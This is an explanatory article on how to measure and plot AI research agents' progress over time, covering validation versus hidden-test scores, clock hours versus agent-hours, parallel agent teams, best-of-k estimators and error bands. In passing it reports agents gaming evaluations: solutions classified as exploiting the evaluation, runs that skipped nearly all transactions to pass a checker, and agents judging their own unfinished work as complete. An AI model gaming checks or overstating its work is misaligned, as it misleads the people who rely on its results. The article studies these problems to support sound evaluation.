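Here rᵢ is the hidden-test reward during interval i, Δtᵢ is the length of that interval, and T is the total time. The reward is the raw score converted to a common scale so that different tasks can be averaged. The result is the time-weighted average of the hidden-test reward, so early improvements count for more because they last longer.

For the invented run, points above the starting program can serve as rewards. The hidden-test curve is at 0 for one hour, 1 for two hours, 7 for three hours and 11 for two hours, which gives 45/8, or about 5.6. The same calculation gives 54/8, or 6.75, for the validation curve. The submission at hour 8 affects neither figure because no time remains after it, so the area does not reflect the drop at the end.

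Bespoke Labs also reports a relative gap between the two areas,

(V − H) / max(|V|, |H|),

where V is the average validation area over a model's tasks and H is the average hidden-test area. In the invented run the gap is 1.1/6.75, or 17%. A larger gap means that less of the visible progress carries over to new data.

The gap alone does not prove overfitting, as Bespoke Labs acknowledges. The hidden examples may be harder. In the Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the leading submissions scored slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, probably because the public data contained more hard examples. A difference in difficulty should appear from the first submission, whereas overfitting should widen the gap with more attempts. The two curves can therefore be more informative than the single percentage.

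Which model leads depends on the hour and the measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution and had the higher average hidden-test reward for about the first three hours. Claude Fable 5.1 had the higher reward after that, but its area under the reward curve didn't pass Astra's until about hour 22. For Fable to take that long to catch up, Astra's average lead in the first three hours must have been roughly six times Fable's average lead over the next nineteen. Bespoke Labs' short announcement, *Introducing AutoResearchExam*, says Astra kept its lead until near the end, which is true of the area but not of the reward at each hour. If the test had lasted 12 hours, Astra would have had the larger area and Fable the better final program.

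Models that submitted more often did not score higher. The correlation between a model's average number of submissions and its hidden-test area was −0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation between models. With so few models, a correlation this weak is hard to distinguish from zero. The correlation also compares different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model submitted more often.

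Bespoke Labs had a language model classify 200 rounds of work from each of nine models to measure how often the agent only tuned the settings of an existing method. The share was 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 47.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but 7.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The two Claude models sometimes compared several variants on their own data before submitting one, so these figures may leave out some of their tuning. The figures also don't show that less tuning caused the Claude models' better results.

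Another experiment fits the idea that good solutions have short descriptions. Bespoke Labs summarized what agents had learned on a task in one sentence and gave it to a fresh agent as a hint for a much shorter run. Over 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's hidden-test reward from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after the full research run. It raised Muse Spark 1.3's reward from 0.403 to 0.447, compared with 0.449 after the full run. The hint therefore produced about 70% of the full run's gain for Opus and nearly all of it for Muse, whose gain was small.

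### The cost of choosing on validation data

AutoResearchExam computes hidden-test scores only for validation records, so its results don't show whether the agent passed over a better program. Researchers have measured this on MLE-bench, which has 75 tasks taken from Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its final submission would have placed high enough among the human competitors.

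In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) gave agents 24 hours on each of 22 of these tasks. The agents estimated their validation scores from the training data. For one agent, the medal rate implied by these estimates kept rising throughout the 24 hours, while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

Toledo and colleagues then chose each agent's final submission from the programs it had already written, using test scores instead of validation scores. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, a large gain given that their best agent won medals in about 47% of attempts. For two of the four agents, also using test scores during the search brought no further benefit. These agents had already written programs good enough to win more medals but had submitted others.

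The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could recover, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck. Submitting several candidates is a more practical remedy. Taking the best test score among the three programs with the highest validation scores added about 10 points. This still uses test data for the final choice, and a real user might have to choose without it.

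An agent can also miss a medal because it chose a slightly worse program or because the test set contains a slightly different sample of examples. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) found that the score needed for bronze is often within 3% of the best score in the competition. MLE-bench also uses its own test sets, while the medal thresholds come from Kaggle's private ones.

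Toledo and colleagues described the loss as overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper involving some of the same researchers, traced most of the decline over long runs to unreliable evaluation. The team first reproduced the decline with agents that wrote their own validation code and chose their own validation examples. A lucky choice of examples could make a weak program look strong. In some runs, a bug in the validation code produced a perfect score that no later program could beat.

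The researchers then split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to score attempts during the search and 10% to choose the final submission. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the labels in the two 10% parts. On 30 MLE-bench tasks, agents under the old arrangement ranked above about 57% of human competitors after 24 hours and 56% after 72 hours. Under the new arrangement, they ranked above about 72% after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours.

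It made little difference whether the final submission was chosen using the data that guided the agents' search or the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted the search data, using the untouched 10% should have led to better choices. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the earlier decline, although they warn that true overfitting could still appear with more computation. The new setup introduced fixed examples, hidden labels and separate scoring together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The submissions the system chose were still about 4 percentile points below the best ones by test score.

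Agents now do much better on these tasks. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals on 57 of the 75 tasks (76%), from one 48-hour run per task. The official leaderboard excludes agents that used test scores as feedback, because their results would be comparable to the runs where Toledo and colleagues let test scores guide the search.

Developers can overfit a held-out set too, by looking at the result, revising the agent and testing again. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes an automated search for more efficient scaffolds, guards against this by starting held-out testing only after the search has finalized a candidate, and by rejecting a candidate that fails instead of revising it.

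### New examples of the same task

Even a held-out set that nobody has reused usually contains new examples of the same task, from the same source and scored the same way. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had agents build models for 15 medical prediction tasks, with the test outcomes hidden throughout. On a diabetes task, two submissions ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with held-out scores of 0.670 and 0.671. But one submission's predicted probabilities were off by less than 1 percentage point on average, and the other's by about 15. A doctor who used the second model to decide whom to treat could be badly misled.

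The score for this task measured only the ranking. When the researchers added the accuracy of the probabilities to the stated goal, the agents' average error fell from 17 percentage points to under 2, and their ranking scores stayed about the same. Five of the 15 tasks also tested the models on patients from a different hospital, study group or period, and performance varied widely.

Model size raises a similar problem. Many research tasks use small models because experiments on them take little compute, and the held-out data then consists of new questions for the same small model. A good score on those questions is evidence that the training method works on that model, but testing whether it works on a production model requires a separate experiment.

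## The time axis: clock hours, agent-hours and number of attempts

In real runs, unlike the invented one, hours and attempts often don't increase in step, so an agent can look fast on one axis and slow on another.

Evaluators measure the length of a run in four main ways. Wall-clock time is all the time that passes during the run, including nights, queues and outages. Agent-hours are the combined working time of all the agents, so nine agents working for one hour use nine agent-hours. Attempts are the candidates that agents submit for scoring. Evaluator calls include those attempts and any scoring that no agent asked for. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of long runs by ByteDance's Seed research team, describes a 12-hour run in which the agent submitted 224 candidates and the scaffold scored another 23 snapshots of its work, making 224 attempts and 247 evaluator calls.

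### Nine agents against one

Suppose nine agents work on the invented task, each making one attempt an hour, and share their results as they go. They reach a score of 64 after two hours, while the single agent needed eight hours.

| To reach a score of 64 | One agent | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clock hours | 8 | 2 |
| Agent-hours | 8 | 18 |
| Attempts | 8 | 18 |

The team is four times as fast as the single agent in clock time, but it needs more than twice as many agent-hours and attempts. The team would therefore suit someone with a deadline, while someone who pays for every experiment would choose the single agent.

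In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a team of nine agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, and shared their findings and code. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if trained on correct answers. The team reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours, which would take one agent 33 days of continuous work.

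The published chart measures time in agent-hours, so it doesn't show that the work took less than a week. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, plots the best human result at 0 hours. The axis counts only the agents' time, so it leaves out the seven days that two researchers spent on that result.

Nine agents are rarely nine times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. *Local Work, Global Progress* (*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026)) studied teams that plan several routes at once and then repair conflicts between them. Each round lasts as long as its slowest response, so the total time is

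T = Σₖ maxᵦ tₖᵦ,

where tₖᵦ is the time that part b of the team takes in round k. When the researchers replayed the same answers one after another, the team was slower than a single agent on every task. Its speed came entirely from working in parallel.

Some researchers count steps instead of minutes. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. If a main agent takes 10 steps and three helpers working in parallel take 4, 6 and 8, the total is 28 steps and the critical path is 18. Dividing the total by the critical path gives an idealised speed-up of about 1.6. The real speed-up may be smaller, because this ratio leaves out slow tools, communication and competition for machines.

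Parallel agents also duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run with four agents in which attempts 101 and 102 made the same change, two minutes apart, and got the same score. The agent that made attempt 102 had read the shared log only at the start of its session. Without sharing, the waste can be much larger. In one experiment in *AutoScientists* (2026), five of six independent agents rediscovered the same first improvement, and duplicates used about a third of the budget.

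Sharing experience doesn't always help, though. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had four agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and sharing produced a faster program in five of seven comparisons. Combining sharing with specialised roles produced the fastest program in all seven. Wen and colleagues likewise found that their nine agents made faster progress when each started with a different research direction.

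### Separating teamwork from extra work

A team of agents does more work than a single agent in the same number of clock hours. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) gave a council of five agents and a single agent 20 minutes each to discover physical laws from simulated experiments. The council got further in all eight pairs of runs, but it made 92 to 169 model calls per run, compared with 10 to 14 for the single agent. The result doesn't show whether the council would have got further with the same number of calls.

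In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks. On a task about classifying the nodes of a network, one agent scored 52.1 on average, while a team of ten sharing a forum scored 79.0. Both had 12 clock hours, but the team used 120 agent-hours and the single agent used 12.

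Ten agents working separately also use 120 agent-hours, and the best of the ten scored 69.1 on average. About 17 of the team's 27-point advantage therefore came from having ten agents try the task, and about 10 came from sharing. Teams of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks.

The average score fell between teams of 64 and teams of 100 agents on all four tasks that Wang and colleagues tested with very large teams, although they had only one to five runs of each size. An agent-hour can therefore add less to the score in a large team than in a small one.

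### What an hour on the clock contains

An hour of wall-clock time can include the model generating text, programs running, and jobs waiting for a free machine. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) report a ten-week project in which one agent designed an image-recognition model. The agent submitted about 150 training jobs, which used around 2,400 hours of GPU time. A typical job took 2.5 hours, and the longest took about six days.

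Queueing and training took about 90% of the ten weeks. A model ten times as fast would have shortened only the other 10%, cutting the project to about nine weeks. The agent ran one experiment at a time because Safdar and Saadeldin wanted to know the effect of each change. Running experiments in parallel would have saved more clock time but made it harder to identify what caused each improvement.

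The time was divided very differently in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026). An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 revised the instructions and code that a second language model used to write strategies for two simple games. Over 12 runs, the agent spent 25.6 of 62.2 hours (41%) reading, planning and editing. Most of the remaining time went to the second model writing strategies. Simulating the games took little time, so faster models would have shortened nearly all of the work.

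Model speed can change how two curves compare. One of Gallego's runs used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the second model and took 6.4 hours for 18 evaluations. Another run with the same game and goal used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead and took 6.1 hours for 7 evaluations. The two curves are almost equally long on a clock axis, but the Gemini curve is more than twice as long on an axis of evaluations. Sonnet's evaluations took longer because it spent more time reasoning.

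The number of attempts is easier to compare across computers than hours are, but agents do different amounts of private testing before each attempt. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions partly because their agents responded to any practical limit by using submissions more carefully.

### Crossing curves and three ways to summarise them

When two best-so-far lines cross, the ranking depends on where the chart stops. For example, suppose the original invented run is run A, and a second invented run, B, starts faster. B's best score is 57 at hour 1 and improves only twice, to 59 at hour 2 and 61 at hour 7. B leads by 59 to 58 at hour 5, but A leads from hour 6 onwards.

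Evaluators often reduce each line to one number. This can be the final score, which leaves out everything that happened earlier, or the time to reach a threshold, which measures how soon the run became good enough. It can also be the area under the line, which, calculated as in the AutoResearchExam example, is the average number of points above the starting score of 50.

| Summary | Run A | Run B | Better run |
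|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 64 | 61 | A |
| Time to reach 55 | 3 hours | 1 hour | B |
| Time to reach 60 | 6 hours | 7 hours | A |
| Average points above the start | 6.75 | 7.9 | B |

The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of summary, since A reaches 60 first but B reaches 55 first. A run that never reaches the threshold has no time to record, and an evaluator who leaves out such runs will make an unreliable agent look fast.

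The area under a curve includes all earlier scores, so a run can lead in score while still trailing in area. If neither run improved after hour 8, A would gain 3 point-hours on B every hour and catch up in area at hour 11, five hours after it took the lead in score. The lead in AutoResearchExam also changed much later by area than by score.

### Measuring search efficiency

Yang and Cao argue that evaluators should report the area alongside the final score. They compared search methods on 12 program-speed tasks from AutoLab, running each method three times per task with 500 evaluations per run. Qwen3-Coder-480B proposed every change, so the methods differed only in which earlier programs the model saw and modified.

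Greedy search runs many separate chains, each building on its own best program. Beam search modifies every program in the current round and keeps up to 64 of the best results. Tree search follows promising branches of a single tree. The fourth method is evolutionary search.

Beam search usually improved fastest at first. After about 120 evaluations, it had built up four generations of changes, while a method with 64 parallel chains had made only one or two changes per chain. Tree and evolutionary search often caught up later. On the *aes128_ctr* task, greedy search had the highest final score, but beam search had a larger area under its score curve. No method had the largest area on every task.

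Yang and Cao also compute a convergence ratio, which is the average height of the line divided by its final height. A ratio of 1 means the run found its best program immediately. Across tasks and methods, the correlation between this ratio and the final score was only 0.40, so the final score is a poor guide to how quickly a run reached it.

They then designed a method called "fluid" that decides during the run which chain to work on next. It picks the available chain with the highest value of

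Uₖ = ρₖ + qₖ + ½√(ln(n + 1) / (nₖ + 1)).

Here ρₖ is the share of the chain's last five attempts that improved it, and qₖ is the quality of its current program relative to the best found so far. The last term gives more weight to chains that have had fewer attempts. In it, nₖ is the chain's number of attempts and n is the total for all chains.

Yang and Cao combined tasks by dividing each area by the best score any method reached on that task. Fluid averaged 0.780 and beam search 0.718. Choosing the best of the four older methods for each task in hindsight would have given 0.784. The comparison probably favours fluid somewhat, because Yang and Cao designed it in response to the older methods' results on the same 12 tasks.

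Measuring the search by its budget of 500 evaluations makes sense when each evaluation is a costly experiment. The number of evaluations doesn't show how much clock time the search took, because up to 32 proposals and evaluations ran at once. Running more at once would finish the search sooner without changing the curve.

### How scores grow over 12 hours

EdgeBench's tasks come from areas such as science, software and formal mathematics. ByteDance's researchers ran five models three times on each task. The table shows the average best-so-far scores out of 100.

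| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The models stay in the same order throughout, so stopping at two hours would have given the same ranking. Individual runs had plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all tasks closely followed the formula

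S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢd / t)^β).

Sₘₐₓ is the score that the curve approaches in the long run, tₘᵢd is the time it takes to reach half of that score, and β controls how steeply the score rises. Because tₘᵢd depends on each model's own ceiling, a model with a low ceiling could reach half of it quickly and still have a lower score than a slower model.

The formula accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average curve, but an average of many rising lines is smooth and easy to fit. Three other S-shaped formulas did almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39. In a harder test, the formula was fitted to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with a typical error below one point for every model. It also fitted runs of 72 hours, but only two models and 18 tasks had runs that long.

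### Plateaus on linear and logarithmic axes

A linear time axis gives every hour the same width, while a logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same width, so the distance from 2 to 4 hours equals the distance from 4 to 8. The same scores can look like a plateau on a linear axis and a steady climb on a logarithmic one.

GLM-5.1 gained 4.4 points between hours 2 and 4. It gained 4.5 between hours 4 and 8, and 4.5 between hours 6 and 12. Its curve flattens on a linear time axis but is almost straight on a logarithmic one, because each doubling of time added roughly the same number of points. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7, 4.1 and 3.2 points over the same periods, so its curve flattens on both kinds of time axis.

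A logarithmic axis also compresses the end of a run. On a chart from hour 2 to hour 12, the last four hours take up 40% of a linear axis and 23% of a logarithmic one. A logarithmic axis can't include zero, so the chart-maker has to choose a starting point. If the axis starts at one minute, the last four hours shrink to 6% of the width.

On a logarithmic axis of attempts, even an agent that learns nothing sets new records at a roughly even pace, so a steady climb isn't evidence of learning.

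### One long run or several short ones

ByteDance's researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 for learning on 17 tasks. For each task, they compared a continuous 12-hour run, in which the agent kept its files and feedback, with the best of six separate two-hour runs that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so experience added about 7 points.

Both arrangements use 12 agent-hours, but the six short runs could run in parallel and finish in two clock hours. By then the continuous agent has worked for only two hours, and the best of six two-hour runs will usually score higher than a single one. The restarts would therefore lead early on a plot against clock time, even though the continuous agent scores higher at equal agent-hours.

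Wang and colleagues got a different result on EdgeBench's network task. Their agents averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared results for 6 hours scored about 5 points more than one agent that ran for 12 hours, although both setups used 12 agent-hours. Even without sharing, using a fixed budget for 6-hour runs and keeping the best one worked better than using it for 12-hour runs.

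The difference may come from where each restart interrupts the agent. On the EdgeBench average, Opus 4.8 gained another 12 points after hour 2, whereas the smaller Qwen model had almost stopped improving by hour 6. Wang and colleagues varied run length on only one task, so the best length for other tasks could be quite different.

### When agents decide how long to work

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found no sign that longer runs produced better work. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. The agents had no time limit and stopped when they chose to. If an agent judged its own work incomplete, the scaffold restarted it, up to five times. A grading model checked each of the 135 submissions against a detailed list of requirements, and none met them all.

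Lee and colleagues used Somers' D to measure the link between running time and the share of requirements met. Somers' D is the share of pairs of runs in which the longer run did better minus the share in which it did worse, so 0 means no link. When they compared runs by the same agent on different papers, D was −0.06 for the scientific requirements (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.14). When they compared runs by different agents on the same paper, D was −0.32, so the longer run did worse in about two thirds of pairs.

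The negative figure mostly reflects differences between agents rather than the effect of giving an agent more time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and met 52% of the scientific requirements, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically ran for 2.9 hours and met 75%. Sol's submissions might still have improved with more time, and DeepSeek's might have been worse if it had been stopped earlier.

Comparing one agent's runs on different papers removes the differences between agents but not those between papers. For example, an agent might finish an easy paper in 3 hours and meet 80% of the requirements, then spend 15 hours on a hard paper, improving from 40% at hour 3 to 60% at the end. The longer run has the lower score even though its last 12 hours added 20 percentage points. An agent may also work longer because its experiments are going badly.

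Evaluators could measure the effect of more time by assigning time limits at random or, as EdgeBench does, by scoring the same run at several points. The effect for these papers might still differ from EdgeBench's, because EdgeBench agents receive feedback on their submissions, while the agents writing papers had to judge their own work. Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had checked its work too leniently in 58 of them. An agent that wrongly judges its work to be finished won't use extra hours.

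## Combining several runs into one curve

The same agent can get very different scores on two runs of the same task with the same budget. A language model normally picks each token at random from several likely ones, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so small differences between runs can grow.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models in two scaffolds and at two randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 bug-fixing tasks. Depending on the combination, the best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst. Results on a single task can vary far more, because averaging over 500 tasks evens out most of the random variation.

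Turning off the random choice of tokens didn't remove the variation, because the software and hardware still introduce tiny numerical differences. In one such pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

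In a long run, a chance event early on has more time to affect the result. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to choose training data for a small model. An early test on 50 examples gave a score of 0.52, against 0.48 for the untrained model. The difference was well within the noise, but the agent spent the next six rounds trying to reproduce it. In another run, an agent tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and gave up on it. A fresh copy of the agent, which started from the same program but had no memory of that test, got the algorithm to work and overtook the original.

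### Mean, median and best lines

Suppose that runs A and B from the previous section came from the same agent, and that a third run, C, barely improved on the starting program. The table shows their best-so-far scores and three ways to combine them.

| Hour | Run A | Run B | Run C | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 57 | 50 | 53 | 52 | 57 |
| 3 | 58 | 59 | 51 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
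| 5 | 58 | 59 | 51 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| 8 | 64 | 61 | 52 | 59 | 61 | 64 |

The mean line estimates the average score of a single run. The median line estimates the score that a single run has an even chance of reaching. The best line shows the result of running all three side by side and keeping the best program at each moment. By hour 8, the three runs have used 24 agent-hours, compared with 8 for a single run.

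The best-score line follows run B at first and run A at the end, so it doesn't show the history of any one run. A developer who published only run A because it finished highest would show a score of 52 at hour 1 instead of 57.

Mean and median lines can differ greatly when a run fails. If run C had ended at 0, the final mean would drop from 59 to 41.7, but the median would still be 61. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, recommend the median for searches over model settings, partly because few people repeat a search often enough for their results to average out. The mean is more useful to someone who will run an agent on hundreds of tasks and cares about the total.

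Averaging runs changes the shape of the curve. If ten runs each jump from 50 to 60 at a different hour, their mean climbs gradually, even though no single run did. For the same reason, the formula that *EdgeBench* fits to its average curves matches them more closely as more tasks are averaged.

### Estimating the best of k runs

An evaluator who has made n runs can estimate the best result of a smaller number, k, by considering every possible group of k runs. For pass/fail tasks, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is called pass@k. If c of the n runs succeeded, the estimate is

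pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. With five runs and two successes, there are ten possible groups of three, and only one consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 0.9.

The group formula is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over repeated experiments. Putting the observed success rate of 40% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives 0.78, but *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) explains that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), which credits the group formula to a 2021 paper, proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer than k runs.

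For graded scores, the evaluator sorts the runs from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₙ, and calculates

best-of-k = Σ C(i − 1, k − 1) xᵢ / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n.

Each score's weight is the share of groups in which it is the highest. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If every score is 0 or 1, the result equals pass@k, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

Suppose five runs score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90. Of the ten groups of three, one has 30 as its highest score, three have 40 and six have 90. The expected best of three is therefore

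(1 × 30 + 3 × 40 + 6 × 90) / 10 = 69.

| Runs per group | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 69 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 90 |

The same agent can have a score of 38, 69 or 90, depending on k. The two higher figures come mostly from one run, which scored 90. If that run had scored 50, the expected best of three would fall from 69 to 45. The best of five is the highest score observed, and another five runs might all score much lower.

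Applying the formula at every point in the runs gives a best-of-k line. Oved and colleagues did this for their evolutionary methods and found that the ranking changed with the number of runs. On a task about planning data transfers, AdaEvolve led EvoX 1.50 to 1.19 (scores in thousandths) with a single run, but EvoX led 1.82 to 1.59 with the best of forty runs.

### When the best of k is a fair description

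Best-of-k describes real use if the user can tell which run is best. Someone who wants a faster program can run an agent five times, check that each program gives correct answers, time them all and keep the fastest. The user then pays for all five runs. The final score should come from scoring the winner again. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that one new score is enough for an unbiased estimate.

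A user with a newly reported bug may have no test that identifies the correct fix. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run and solved 52.9% at least once in five runs. A user who can't tell good fixes from bad ones should expect a success rate closer to 34.4%. If the agent has to succeed every time, the relevant figure is the share of tasks it solved in all five runs, which was 15.5%.

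An unreliable checker makes best-of-k worse, because each additional run is another chance to fool it. In Oved and colleagues' study, two of AdaEvolve's forty runs on the transaction-scheduling task used the trick of skipping nearly all the transactions. The pass@k formula gives a 5% chance that a single run includes the trick and a 44% chance that at least one of ten runs does.

Comparing only the best runs can also hide a difference in reliability. *EvoSignal* (2026) presents a method for designing programs that control traffic lights. Over three runs, the full method averaged 0.3973 and a version without one component averaged 0.3940, but their best runs scored 0.39774 and 0.39768.

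On some tasks, repeated runs make little difference. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did 50 short computer tasks five times each, taking about 90 seconds per task. It got the same score in all five runs on 48 of the tasks. The share of tasks solved was 87.2% for a single run and 88.0% for the best of five.

### Average and best scores on research tasks

Repetition matters much more in ResearchGym, the February 2026 benchmark in which agents try to improve on the older methods from recent papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 agent three times on each of five tasks. They divided each score by that of the paper's withheld method, so a score of 1 matches the published result. The average was 0.39 across all runs and 0.76 across the best run on each task.

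The agent beat the strongest method it had been given in only 1 of the 15 runs. That run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also beat the published solution overall. It scored 0.589 and 0.525 on the task's two measures, while the published solution scored 0.463 and 0.602. Averaging the two ratios puts the run 7% ahead.

A best-of-three line would show this success but not how rare it was. It can also make weak results look strong. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the best run scored 0.94 of the published result, but the method supplied at the start already scored about 0.99.

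Li and colleagues ran each of seven models three times on each of AutoLab's 36 tasks in June and July 2026, for 756 runs in all.

| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 |

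The gap between the strongest and weakest models is 0.237 by average score and 0.122 by best score. Li and colleagues conclude that the models differ more in reliability than in their best results. The gap narrows partly because scores can't exceed 1 and a model that often scores 0 has more to gain from extra runs.

Failures seem to account for much of DeepSeek's low average. It scored 0 in 13 of 57 runs on 19 of the tasks. After it received a file of lessons it had written about another task, none of its 57 new runs scored 0, and its average rose by 0.093. The scaffold also affected reliability. Kimi's average rose by 0.055 with its own scaffold, but no model's best-of-three score differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds.

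On the four tasks about programming graphics processors, Opus had the higher average score (0.617 versus 0.493), but GPT-5.5 had the higher best score (0.722 versus 0.702). Four tasks are too few to settle which model can reach the higher score, and GPT-5.5's best score fell to 0.476 in its own scaffold. Some of the best scores are also suspect, because Li and colleagues classified 16 of the 252 best-of-three solutions across all models and tasks as exploiting the evaluation, including eight by GPT-5.5.

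### Runs that fail or stop early

Garikaparthi and colleagues count a failed run as 0. On a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, one run scored 41.85 and two failed, so the average is 13.95, which is far from the score of any single run. Leaving out the failures would raise the average to 41.85 and make the agent look dependable.

Printing the number of valid runs beside the average helps readers tell failed runs from poor results. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) does this, and one of its entries for an image-recognition task shows an accuracy of 0.667 with two valid runs out of three. If the failed run counted as 0, both valid runs must have had almost perfect accuracy, which would be a good reason to check them for errors.

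Runs that stop early cause a similar problem. If run C ends just after hour 5 and the chart-maker drops it from the average, the mean line jumps from 56 to 58.5 even though no agent has improved. If run B ends instead, the line falls to 54.5, although a single run's best-so-far score can never fall.

The usual remedy is to carry the stopped run's best score forward, since its best program still exists. Li and colleagues do this when measuring how quickly agents find good solutions. Carrying the score forward is reasonable if the agent chose to stop, but if a server failure ended the run, the flat line understates what the agent would have achieved.

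Missing runs can also change the weight of each task. If one task has three valid runs and another has only one, pooling all four gives the first task three times the weight. Li and colleagues avoid this by averaging the runs within each task, then averaging the results across tasks.

### What the error bands measure

A shaded band around a line can represent any of several quantities. The three invented runs ended at 64, 61 and 52, with a mean of 59.

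| Band | Width at hour 8 |
|---|---|
| Lowest to highest run | 52 to 64 |
| One standard deviation | 59 ± 6.2 |
| One standard error of the mean | 59 ± 3.6 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 59 ± 15.5 |

The standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while the standard error and confidence interval describe uncertainty about their average. With only three runs, the confidence interval is wide because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. One figure in the ResearchGym paper shows a 95% confidence band in one panel and bars from the lowest to the highest run in another.

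Bands also differ in which source of variation they measure. Repeating the same tasks shows how much luck affects the result, but not whether the result would hold for other tasks. To estimate how much the average depends on the choice of tasks, evaluators often use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) applies this method to agents that tune model settings. Some of its agents ran only once, and it cautions that their intervals reflect the choice of tasks and do not measure variation between runs.

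A band can cover variation between both runs and test items if we resample the runs first and then the items within each run. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does this for trained agents, because resampling only the items understates the uncertainty. Its intervals are still approximate, since three training runs can form only ten different resamples. Adding runs can also narrow the band considerably. In reinforcement learning experiments in *CRAX* (2026), the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five.

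When estimating how much runs vary, a whole best-so-far line counts as one observation, so its points can't replace extra runs. Run A's best score so far is 58 at hours 3, 4 and 5 because it comes from the same attempt, and every later point depends on what the agent had learned by then. Treating eight hourly points as eight independent observations would make the standard error too small by a factor of at least √8, or about 2.8.

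Bootstrap bands can mislead on best-of-k lines. A bootstrap sample of three runs can never contain a score above the best of the three, so the band leaves out higher scores that other runs might have reached. In Lourie and colleagues' simulations of random search, bootstrap bands were nearly accurate at the start of the curve but missed the true value increasingly often towards the end. Their alternative method covers the whole curve at once, but in their example it needed about 6.25 times as many samples as the largest k. At that ratio, a band for the best of five runs would take about 31 runs.

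The method assumes that the scores are independent. That holds for separate runs of an agent, if they share no notes or results, but not for the attempts within one run.

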